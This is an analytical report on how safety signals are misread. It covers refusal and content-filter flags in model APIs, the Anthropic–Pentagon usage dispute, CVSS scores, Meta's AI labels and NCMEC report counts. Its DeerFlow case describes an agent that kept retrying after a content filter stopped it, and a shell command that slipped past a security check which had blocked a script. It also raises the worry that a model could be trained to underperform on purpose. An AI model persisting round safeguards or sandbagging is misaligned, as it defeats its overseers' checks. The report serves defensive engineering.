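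There is some evidence against this conclusion, and wording may have mattered more in private than it seemed to in public. In February, Amodei wrote that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new draft, "I think we are very close here."

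### The case for each side

The government can argue that the public elects it, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits overrules their judgement about what should be legal. Vague limits are especially dangerous in wartime, because an officer with minutes to act can't wait for lawyers to agree on what "autonomous" means.

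The government also fears that a developer could train its moral views into a model, making it perform worse at tasks the developer dislikes. Testing might not reveal this, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would not prevent it. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

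Anthropic can answer that it knew how Claude fails and judged it not reliable enough to kill people without human control, but never tried to choose the military's missions. A manufacturer does not take over the customer's authority by warning against using its product beyond its tested limits. If the Department disagreed, it could buy from another company, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

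Anthropic's bans had also been in place for two years, during which the Department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. A limit based on what is "lawful" changes whenever the law does, and the government is usually the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret.

Both arguments seem strong on who should set the limits. The government's is much weaker as a defence of what it did next, because a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. Hegseth went further and ordered every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what could make them a supply-chain risk.

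Even if the Department had accepted both bans, its own officials would have applied them. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or switch off a deployed model, so those officials would have decided, case by case, whether a project counted as mass surveillance. If they had interpreted a ban differently than Anthropic did, Anthropic probably wouldn't have known unless someone told it.

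## Case reports: refusal and content-filter flags in model APIs

A misread field in an API response often leaves evidence, whereas a misread contract can go unnoticed for years. The provider publishes what each value means, the deployer can log the response, and if the program that received it is open source, anyone can read its code. Case reports, which describe single failures and usually come from bug trackers and forums, sometimes combine this evidence.

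### How providers report a stop

Every response from a web service has an HTTP status, a number that shows whether the server could process the request. A status of 200 means success, and 400 or above means an error. When a safety system stops a model, some providers return a success status and others return an error, and they use different terms for the stop.

OpenAI's value is "content_filter", and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives "refusal". Google has an older format, covered in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, and a newer one, covered in Google's *Safety settings*. The table also includes GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu. The GLM values come from DeerFlow's *Tool-Using Agents Must Handle Provider Safety Termination Signals Correctly* (2026), a blog post by an open-source agent project that had trouble with such flags.

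| Provider | How the stop arrives | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Successful response | "refusal" | None, or partial text that the receiver should discard |
| OpenAI (Chat Completions) | Successful response | "content_filter" | Some content missing |
| Google, older format | Successful response | "SAFETY", "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", "SPII" and others | Cleared |
| Google, newer format | HTTP 400 error | "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content", "blocklist" | Withheld |
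| GLM | End of a streamed response, otherwise possibly an error | "sensitive" when streaming | Streamed text may already have arrived |

A reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms that a blocked request in the older format returns HTTP 200. If our retailer moved from Google's older format to the newer one, its monitoring would show more errors even if the filters blocked the same messages.

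These fields don't cover every refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds. A classifier, a separate system that checks for policy violations, can stop the response, which produces the "refusal" value. The API can reject the input with an HTTP 400 error. The model can also decline in its own words, which the API returns as an ordinary text response.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent for another customer's address, and the model writes, "I'm sorry, I can't share that." The stop reason would be "end_turn", the value for a normal ending. If the retailer counted "refusal" flags to measure how often its agent declined requests, it would miss every such reply.

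Descriptions of the flag differ on whether the model or a classifier caused the refusal. Documentation on docs.rs for a programming library describes the value as "The model refused to answer." The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, says a classifier intervened over a potential policy violation. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives both explanations, first that Claude declined to respond and then that safety classifiers return the value. An engineer who believed the model had refused might spend days rewording the system prompt to make the model less cautious, which may do little if a separate classifier triggered the flag.

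OpenAI's format also uses the word "refusal", but as the name of a field next to the answer's text. In OpenAI's sample response, that field is empty and the stop reason is "stop". Software written for Anthropic's API that checked OpenAI's stop reasons for "refusal" would never find it.

### One refused request, step by step

Suppose the retailer's agent runs on Claude Fable 5. A customer receives a suspicious text message in the retailer's name and asks the agent what the linked program would do to her phone. A classifier mistakes her question for a request for help with malware.

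Without a fallback, the retailer's software receives HTTP 200, an empty answer, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". Software that checks only the HTTP status would treat the request as successful and show the customer a blank reply. If the classifier had stopped the model halfway through, the customer would see half an answer.

If the retailer turns on automatic fallback, the API passes the refused request to another model (Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's documented example). The response then has the stop reason "end_turn" and an empty field for refusal details. It names Opus 4.8 as the model, and a "fallback block" at the start of the content records which model declined and why.

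The customer then asks how to delete the message. Anthropic's API keeps a record of the conversation's fallback for about an hour, so it normally sends her follow-up straight to Opus 4.8. This response has no fallback block because no model declined this time. The only remaining evidence of the fallback is the model's name and a list of attempts, which has a fallback entry for Opus 4.8 and none for Fable 5.

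| Situation | Receiver checks only HTTP status | Receiver checks only stop reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Success | Refusal | A classifier stopped Fable 5 |
| Fallback | Success | Normal answer | A classifier stopped Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered |
| Follow-up question | Success | Normal answer | Opus 4.8 answered, and Fable 5 never ran |
| Fallback model overloaded | Success | Refusal | A classifier stopped Fable 5, and the API did not try Opus 4.8 |

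In the second and third rows, the customer does get a "normal answer", but the retailer would be wrong to assume that Fable 5 wrote it. If the retailer had tested only Fable 5 with its prompt and refund tool, those tests would not cover these replies. It could avoid this by naming up to three fallback models itself instead of accepting Anthropic's choice.

The last row could lead to a different mistake. The same question might get an answer on a quiet afternoon and a refusal during the Christmas rush, and an engineer who saw only stop reasons might think Anthropic had made its classifier stricter.

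Streaming, where the answer arrives piece by piece, can also cause errors. If the classifier intervenes partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. The first event in the stream names Fable 5, so software that reads the model's name there would attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

Refusal signals also vary between Anthropic's own products. In a batch of requests, a refused request comes back marked "succeeded", with the refusal recorded inside the result. Anthropic notes that in Managed Agents, a service still in beta, the stop reason for a refused turn can be "end_turn" and the refusal details can be missing. Developers using that service therefore have to check both fields, while either one is enough in the ordinary API.

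Reporting a refusal as a success can be justified because the server processed the request, and because programmers often write software to retry automatically after an error. Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. But Anthropic also tells developers that responses with a stop reason, unlike errors, contain "valid content". This is hard to reconcile with a refusal that returns an empty answer or partial text that developers should discard. Anthropic advises them to count refusals separately from errors and to raise an alert if the number of refusals diverges from the number of answers that fallback models supply.

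### The DeerFlow case

DeerFlow is an open-source framework from the Chinese company ByteDance for agents that do research and write reports. Its bug report *Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (17 May 2026) describes a run on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which a user asked in Chinese for a summary of the past week's political and economic news.

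The agent searched the web several times and began writing its report to a file. From then on, the model's responses repeatedly included both the value "content_filter" and a tool call (an instruction to write a file or run a command). DeerFlow ran those tool calls despite the flag. Each file broke off at about the same place, in a line about Donald Trump's visit to China.

The agent found that the file was only 2,596 bytes long, so it tried other ways to write the report. DeerFlow's security check blocked a Python script but let through a truncated shell command. The agent kept trying until someone cancelled the run.

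Moonshot uses the value "content_filter" to mean that its filter left content out, and a different value for a normal tool call. DeerFlow's code checked neither value. It decided what to do by checking whether the response contained a tool call, and it treated any tool call as a complete instruction. DeerFlow therefore overlooked the flag and misread the tool call, which in a filtered response may be only the beginning of what the model was going to write.

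Anthropic's sample code for tool use avoids this problem because it runs a tool only when the stop reason is "tool_use". But it treats every other response as final, including a refusal, so a developer who copies it still has to check why the response ended.

The DeerFlow case produced a useless report and wasted some computing. The damage could be worse for our retailer. A filter might cut off an email after "We will refund you in full" and before "once you return the item", and the email tool would send the incomplete message. Requiring a person to approve the tool call would help only if that person noticed the missing words.

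The bug report is good evidence of how the failure happened, because it gives the sequence of responses and identifies the rule in DeerFlow's code that caused it. Under the same rule, DeerFlow would run a filtered tool call from any other provider that sent one. The report doesn't establish what triggered the filter, although the responses repeatedly broke off at the same sentence, which suggests that the next words did.

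It also can't show how often this happens. DeerFlow's code repository has more than 67,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, but counting failures would require a record of every run that ended in a filtered tool call. Users report the failures they notice, and an agent that won't stop is easier to notice than a file missing its last paragraph. Companies with closed software have little reason to publish such failures.

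A truncated file alone doesn't show why the output stopped, either. Four days later, another bug report, DeerFlow's *Large write_file failures amplify token usage* (2026), described incomplete file-writing calls but didn't mention a filter. Its log shows outputs of exactly 8,192 tokens, the units in which models produce text, so the model had probably reached a length limit. An engineer who saw only the files, and not the stop reason, could easily confuse this problem with a content filter stopping the output.

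### The fix and its limits

The person who reported the bug could not find out what some of DeerFlow's supported providers send when a filter interrupts a response, and asked other users for help. The bug report listed what was known about Moonshot, Anthropic and Google, and proposed a new component to check the stop reason before any tool ran.

DeerFlow announced the fix in its blog post of 22 May. When a response has both a recognized safety value and a tool call, the new component deletes the tool call, keeps any text the model had written, and adds an explanation for the user. It logs the names of the tools it stopped but not their arguments, because these might contain the filtered material.

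The component recognizes OpenAI's "content_filter", Anthropic's "refusal" and several of Google's values by default, but it doesn't recognize GLM's "sensitive" until the deployer adds it. The deployer's list replaces the default one, so a deployer that entered only a rule for GLM would lose the protection for Anthropic and Google. DeerFlow points this out and provides a full list to copy. According to DeerFlow's documentation page *Middlewares*, the component runs only if the deployer has enabled it.

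DeerFlow also counts Google's value "RECITATION" as a safety stop. Google uses it when a response may be reciting existing material. Stopping the tool call is still sensible because the output is incomplete, but a deployer that used DeerFlow's log to count safety incidents would include some that had nothing to do with dangerous content.

The fix covers only signals that arrive inside a model's response. In April, a DeerFlow user had reported an HTTP 422 error with the message "output new_sensitive (1027)" (*unprocessable_entity_error*, 2026). The message looks like it came from another provider's content filter, but DeerFlow receives it as a failed request, which a different part of DeerFlow has to handle.

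### What translation loses

A company that uses several models can use a gateway, such as LiteLLM, to handle these differences. The main field in LiteLLM's translation has only five possible values, all taken from OpenAI: "stop", "length", "tool_calls", "function_call" and "content_filter".

Only "content_filter" relates to safety. If a gateway used it for both Anthropic's "refusal" and Google's "SPII" (sensitive personal information), a deployer reading the main field could not tell whether a filter had stopped malware or a home address. Anthropic's "pause_turn" has no counterpart among the five. It means the model hasn't finished and the software should send the response back to let it continue. Translating it as "stop" would mark an unfinished answer as finished.

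Gateways also have to keep their translations up to date. In April 2026, LiteLLM merged a correction that CodSpeed, a performance-testing service, lists as *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming*. It concerns OpenAI's newer Responses format, which gives each response an overall status. The title implies that streamed refusals previously had a different status. If so, software that relied on the status could have mistaken refusals for complete answers.

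A gateway can also lose signals on the way to the provider. Anthropic's server-side fallback needs a beta header, a line in the request that turns on an experimental feature. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes about three hours in February when cloud platforms rejected requests because the gateway had forwarded Anthropic beta headers they didn't support. LiteLLM now drops any beta header that isn't on its list for that provider.

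This solved the immediate problem, but a new header will go missing until someone updates the list. Anthropic introduced its fallback after the incident, so a deployer with an old list might request fallback and not get it. LiteLLM lets deployers refresh the list without restarting, or schedule a refresh every 24 hours.

One library on docs.rs replaces any stop reason not on its list with "Other" and discards the original value. Its list has six of Anthropic's seven current values. The seventh, for a response that filled the model's context window, would become "Other", as would any safety value Anthropic added later. Strands Agents, by contrast, has separate values for a content filter, a guardrail and a refusal, and its definition also accepts values that aren't on its list.

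Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, keeps the flag but mostly doesn't act on it. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* explains that by default, a filtered response causes an error only if it is empty. If the response contains partial text, or a sentence such as "I cannot help with that", the framework passes the text on as ordinary output. Developers who want an error for every filtered response must turn on an extra feature, which also saves the full response for inspection.

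The default works well enough in a chat window, where the customer can read the refusal and ask something else, but it causes problems when no one checks the output. If the retailer used Pydantic AI to write product descriptions overnight, "I cannot help with that" could appear on its website as the description of a kitchen knife.

### When a flag is taken as proof of misuse

A receiver can also read too much into a flag. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger its "cyber" (hacking), "bio" (biological harm) and "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models) categories. The same goes for "general_harms", which covers the rest of its usage policy. A retailer that suspended every customer with a "cyber" flag would suspend the one who asked about the suspicious text message, even though she did nothing wrong.

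The retailer may even have caused the flag itself. Anthropic's remaining category, "reasoning_extraction", covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. These refusals usually come from the wording of a prompt, such as an instruction to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering. That wording can be in the deployer's system prompt or a tool's description, where the customer would never have seen it. Google's reason "OTHER" for rejecting a prompt is similarly ambiguous, because Google Cloud's explanation of it mentions unsupported languages.

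Anthropic's pricing hints at how reliable each category is. Anthropic charges the deployer for a refusal that comes before any output only in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Those low volumes don't show that nearly all flags in these categories are correct, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion. If a category produced 100 flags in a month and 50 were mistaken, the volume of false positives would be low even though half the flags were wrong.

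In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview 05-20 is treating my prompt as unsafe*, One_people mistook a length limit for a safety block. The user complained that Google's model was blocking harmless requests and quoted an error message with the stop reason 2. In Google Cloud's list of codes, 2 means that the response reached its maximum length, and 3 means a safety stop. A reply did not correct the mistake and suggested adjusting the safety settings. That would not have helped, and loosening them could have removed protection.

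Other complaints are harder to judge because forum posts rarely include enough of the input. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that research runs on company files ended as "incomplete" because of a content filter, and that nothing in the files should have triggered it. The filter may have been wrong, or it may have reacted to something the user hadn't noticed.

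Deployers have a commercial reason to take even doubtful flags seriously. DeerFlow's blog post lists the published penalties for repeated policy violations, which at OpenAI range from warnings to closing the deployer's account. OpenAI and Zhipu both ask deployers to send an identifier for each end user, so that they can trace abuse to one person without blaming the whole company. The retailer can send these identifiers instead of suspending customers after a single flag.

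An agent that keeps retrying can also mislead the provider. In the DeerFlow case, one request for a news summary produced a series of filtered responses. A provider that counted flags per account could mistake this for a user repeatedly trying to get around the filter.

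## Experience with shared formats: vulnerability scores, image labels and abuse reports

Software companies have rated security flaws on a common scale for about twenty years, so researchers can check how people use the ratings. AI image labels and AI-related child abuse reports are newer, but each led to a public misunderstanding that outsiders could later trace to its source.

### One flaw, several scores

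A known security flaw in software usually gets a catalogue number, called a CVE, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions. Four cover how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. The fifth, called scope, covers whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The last three cover how badly an attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability.

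A fixed formula turns the answers into a score. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as "high" and 9.0 or above as "critical". Many companies use the NVD as their main source of scores.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compare ratings of a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Four organizations had published ratings, and two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves added their own. The assessors differed on two of the eight questions, and the standard formula converts their answers into these scores:

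| Assessor | Attack complexity | Access rights needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts disagree on both questions but arrive at the same score, so anyone who compared only the scores would think they agreed. Some of the differences may be legitimate, because suppliers of Linux systems switch on different protections by default, which can make the same attack harder on one system than on another.

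Zhang and colleagues analysed 43,997 flaws that both the NVD and another organization, often the software's vendor, had scored, and found that the two scores differed for 26,931 (61%). From discussions with the NVD, six other scoring organizations and seven further experts, they identified eight explanations, including vague descriptions, information that only the vendor has, ambiguous rules and mistakes.

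Agreement with the NVD appears to have improved. Until January 2025, 48% of the scoring organizations typically differed from the NVD on at least one question, and afterwards 16% did. But this comparison counts a flaw as agreed if the NVD never scored it, and the NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024, so some of the apparent agreement may come from unscored flaws.

In April 2026, NIST, which runs the NVD, announced that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organization submitting a flaw had already provided one (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. More flaws will now have only the submitter's score, and a company that assumes the NVD has confirmed that score will be wrong more often.

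### Definitions that few people read

People also disagree when they have the same information. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, gave descriptions of common flaws to 196 people who use CVSS at work. One flaw lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when someone visits. Only 58% of participants answered that the victim has to do something, although the official examples count visiting the page as an action. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw where the study examined it.

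Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Each person rated four flaws, so if the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one rating, as few as 17% of the individual ratings may have changed.

Wunder and colleagues also tested whether participants knew the rules. The official documentation limits the availability question to the performance and operation of the affected service, but 57% of participants thought it also covered the availability of data. This is a rare direct comparison between a format's official definition and what its users think it means.

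About 30% of participants had never consulted the documentation, and few had taken FIRST's course. Participants who answered more of the questions about the rules correctly also rated flaws more accurately, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Precise definitions do little good in a document that people don't open, so they might work better inside an online calculator, which 77% of participants used when scoring.

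### Why companies treat severity as risk

A severity score such as CVSS describes how bad an attack could be, but risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular company would lose. The NVD warns that CVSS does not measure risk, yet 56% of participants in a study by Wunder and colleagues used it in risk assessments and 59% used it to decide which flaws to fix first.

That can be reasonable if they adjust the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that a vendor can't know how each customer has installed its product, so the vendor's base score describes a reasonable worst case. It assumes that the system has no extra protection and that attackers have a working method of attack, although such a method is known for only 3% to 5% of flaws. FIRST expects customers to adjust the score for their own circumstances.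 In one of its examples, a score of 9.3 falls to 7.7 for a system behind a firewall and an intrusion-prevention system.

The base score is free and available immediately, while adjusting it takes work for every system a company owns. Most participants in Wunder and colleagues' study knew that relying on the base score could waste effort on the wrong flaws. But only 55% used the optional adjustments, and their workplaces largely determined whether they did. For many of them, the problem was a lack of time or permission, not a misunderstanding.

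The base score can also be high because information is missing. If a vendor announces a flaw without any details, the NVD assumes the worst and enters 10.0. A score of 10.0 can therefore mean either that a flaw is devastating or that the public knows almost nothing about it.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) tested what happens when a company uses severity alone to choose which security flaws to examine. The study took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores as of 30 days after publication, and assumed a company had time to examine 5% of them. Forty of the flaws later entered a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

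The 5% of flaws with the highest CVSS scores included five of those 40 flaws, while a random choice of the same size would have included about two. The top 5% by EPSS, a separate score that estimates the probability of an attack within 30 days, included 16. CVSS did worse partly because many flaws share the same score. Flaws rated 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and because there wasn't room for all of them, the publication date determined which were included. Among flaws published in early 2026, the CVSS list included four of 11 and the EPSS list included three, but these numbers are too small to favour either score.

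Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are more critical of EPSS. They applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement among them. Fewer than 20% of the flaws they examined in the government catalogue had an EPSS estimate above 50% at any point before they were listed.

Both findings can be true, because a low probability can still be higher than most. One flaw made Martinuz and Ceravolo's EPSS shortlist a week after publication with an estimate of 3.5%. By 30 days after publication, the estimate had risen to 64%, and the flaw entered the catalogue about two months later. A company that ignored everything below 50% would still have caught the flaw before it entered the catalogue, but not in that first week.

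### Statements that tools ignore

A product can contain a flawed component without being at risk, for example if it never runs the faulty part. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) describes the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a format for stating whether a flaw affects a product. A VEX statement names the product, the flaw and a status, such as "not affected".

*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven scanning tools handle VEX statements. The tools read a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's parts, and look up known flaws in each part. In one test, the VEX statement was irrelevant to the flaw, and all seven tools correctly reported the flaw. In the other, the tools should have suppressed the report because of the statement. One tool did so,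 one warned that it could not use the statement, and five reported the flaw without a warning.

Most of the tools didn't support the statement, which is different from misreading it. The error was also on the safe side, since it caused a needless alarm. Some developers updated their tools after Rosso and colleagues told them the results.

Another of their tests found a more dangerous failure. When the list identified a component only by CPE, the naming scheme that the NVD uses, five of the seven tools did not report a known flaw and gave no adequate warning. One of them displayed the component but had not used its CPE name to look for flaws. A company that took the empty result to mean "no known flaws" would have misread it, because the result was empty by default and the tool had not checked.

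### "Made with AI"

Two metadata standards let software record how an image was made. C2PA, from an industry coalition, attaches a signed history to the file. IPTC, from a standards body for the news industry, includes a field for the type of source. That field has one value for images generated entirely by AI and another for images that combine AI-generated parts with other material.

Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, relying partly on such metadata. It then found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study Meta submitted. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which editing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative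 fill tool triggered the label.

The metadata correctly recorded that someone had used an AI tool, but Meta misread this as a claim about how the whole picture had been made. If Photoshop used the IPTC value for partly generated images, the metadata distinguished these from fully generated ones, and Meta's label omitted that distinction.

In July, Meta renamed its "Made with AI" label "AI info" but kept using C2PA and IPTC metadata, as The Decoder's *Meta responds to criticism, changes 'Made with AI' label to 'AI info'* reports. Meta later moved the label to a less prominent place for content that people had only edited with AI, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images*.

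The new label is less likely to suggest that a photographer faked a picture, but it also gives viewers less information. Someone who sees no label on a post might assume that AI played no part, even if the picture is heavily edited. Google chose to describe the edit itself. *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos* (Fisher, 2024) announced in October 2024 that the app would show when someone had edited a photo with AI.

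Meta learned of its mistake within about two months because photographers could see the label on their own photos and knew how they had made them. Such complaints reveal wrongly applied labels but not missing ones, since someone who posts an AI-generated picture and gets no label has little reason to report it.

### What the "Generative AI" box meant

US companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark images and videos in a report as AI-generated. The technical documentation defines such a file as containing "content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence", according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

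Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, interviewed NCMEC and several companies and found that the companies used the form's "Generative AI" box for different things. A report with the box checked could involve a new AI-generated image, a text prompt asking for one, or a known image of a real child that a company had found in its training data.

NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025, of which 380,000 came from Amazon. In July 2025, the New York Times ran a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet", and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. The newspaper issued a correction the next day, explaining that the total included attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction did not mention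 training data.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had checked data intended for training its models against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. "Generative AI" referred to the project for which Amazon was checking the files, but the public thought it meant the files were AI-generated.

Most of the reports were also false. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported 1,098,047 detections for 2025. Human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6%.

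Amazon had deliberately set a low threshold for a match. This made sense for cleaning training data, where discarding a harmless picture hardly matters, but not for reports that NCMEC makes available to the police. Amazon scanned billions of items, so it wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800. Nearly all its flags were still wrong because real abuse images were so rare, and most of our retailer's toxicity flags were wrong for the same reason.

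It is not clear how Amazon's reports entered the AI total. Pfefferkorn describes Amazon as ticking the box 380,000 times, but according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated in three years. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the files. Perhaps Amazon marked whole reports instead of files, or NCMEC counted everything from Amazon's account, which was called Amazon AI Services.

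NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025:

| Subject of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Detections by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
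| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | More than 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports therefore came from companies checking training data. The rise was still real, and dismissing it would be another misreading. The categories other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000 reports, compared with at most 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's staff also classified more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated.

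Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single box with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was already modernizing the system, but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to provide. A box for "found in training data" could have prevented the headlines, but it would not have revealed the false matches. NCMEC needed the files or their fingerprints to detect those, and Amazon had sent neither. NCMEC did not learn about the false matches until about a week before Pfefferkorn heard from it in January.

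### How AI safety signals differ

The comparison with software security is closest when an AI model has an ordinary security flaw. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. It found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in the code of at least one project on GitHub, but could not tell whether the projects' developers had misunderstood the warnings, ignored them or never seen them.

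A model can pass a scan of its file and code and still give dangerous advice, so a deployer should not treat a clean scan as a general safety rating.

Signals about a model's behaviour, such as refusal rates, are harder to compare than CVSS severity scores. A CVE number identifies one flaw, so two assessors can at least try to rate the same thing, but two companies that report different refusal rates may have used different prompts or filters. Researchers can also check CVSS scores against a catalogue of later attacks. Collections of AI incidents exist, but incident reports rarely record which refusal rate or toxicity score the deployer had relied on.

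Refusal flags also get less feedback from the people they affect. Photographers could see Meta's label, but a customer whose message triggers a filter usually sees only an apology or a blank reply, so she can't tell the retailer that it has misunderstood the flag. FIRST can rewrite the CVSS rules and NCMEC can change its form, but no single organization controls what a refusal flag means.

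## Current AI standards: which meanings they fix and which they leave open

Two companies that share a safety signal can agree on its format, so that software reads the right field, and on its vocabulary, so that "high" means the same to both. They can also agree on what the receiver must do, such as withhold a text or ask a person. MCP's tool annotations have a common format and rough definitions, but each host decides what to do about a tool labelled destructive. Most current AI standards similarly leave the response up to the receiver.

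### Bills of materials for AI

The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both now cover AI models as well as ordinary software.

AI bills of materials work well for identifying which model a company is using. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives an example entry for Alibaba's Qwen-7B that includes a code for the exact revision on Hugging Face, because models often lack ordinary version numbers. One repository may also hold several compressed copies of a model, and each can have its own entry. If a retailer tested one copy and deployed another, its bill of materials could reveal the mistake.

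Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX standard has an optional field, *safetyRiskAssessment*, for recording the result of a general safety risk assessment as "serious", "high", "medium" or "low". These levels come from an EU method for assessing product risks, according to the field's reference page.

The European Commission's *EU general risk assessment methodology* (2015) combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. It is meant only for the authorities that check products already on sale, and it tells manufacturers, importers and distributors not to use it for their own products. The scale that SPDX offers producers for describing their products was therefore not designed for producers to use.

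The restriction exists because an authority usually assesses one breach of the rules to decide how urgently to act, while a manufacturer has to consider every relevant hazard before selling a product. An authority's "low" rating may mean only that a known fault doesn't justify a recall, but a buyer who saw "low" in a bill of materials would probably read it as a rating of the whole product.

The method also requires a specific scenario for how someone gets hurt. For a part that goes into other products, such as a radio that controls a crane, the European Commission wants the scenario to involve the final product. A language model is also such a part, but its developer rarely knows what the final product will be.

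Suppose two developers sell similar models. One assesses its model for use as a shopping assistant and enters a risk level of "low". The other also considers a medical helpline and enters "serious", because the method takes the highest level found in any scenario. Both values are valid, and the SPDX definition doesn't require developers to name the scenario. The retailer might choose the first model because its developer had considered fewer uses.

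SPDX warns that its categories differ from those in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, recruitment software is high-risk because of its purpose, but an assessor using the product-safety method might rate the same software "medium". A company that searched its bills of materials for "high" to find systems the Act classes as high-risk could miss this software. The search would also miss anything marked "serious", the level above "high".

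The warning is out of date because it refers to the "provisional agreement" on the Act, which became law in 2024. Newer product-safety rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also call for a methodology for national authorities to establish risk levels, so a reader who looks up "the EU method" may find a different document from the one SPDX borrowed.

CycloneDX uses open questions instead of risk levels. AppThreat's *cdx_15.ModelCard_ModelCardConsiderations*, a reference page for version 1.5, lists questions about ethical risks, effects on disadvantaged groups, and the kinds of data a model handles badly. Crystaldoc.info's *CycloneDX::FairnessAssessment* documents a programming library that stores the group at risk, the harms, the benefits, and the remedy as optional text.

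Two producers could therefore fill in the CycloneDX fields very differently and both comply. One might write "may contain bias" and the other give error rates for each age group. Software can't compare these two answers, but the CycloneDX fields are arguably still safer than the SPDX field, because a person can see that "may contain bias" is vague, whereas "low" looks precise.

Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard covering both syntax and semantics. But version 1.7 still only recommends a model card for a machine-learning component, according to the documentation for SBoM, a programming library. SPDX has a stricter rule for licences. Its AI profile requires exactly one concluded licence for every AI package, according to the profile's overview, *AI*.

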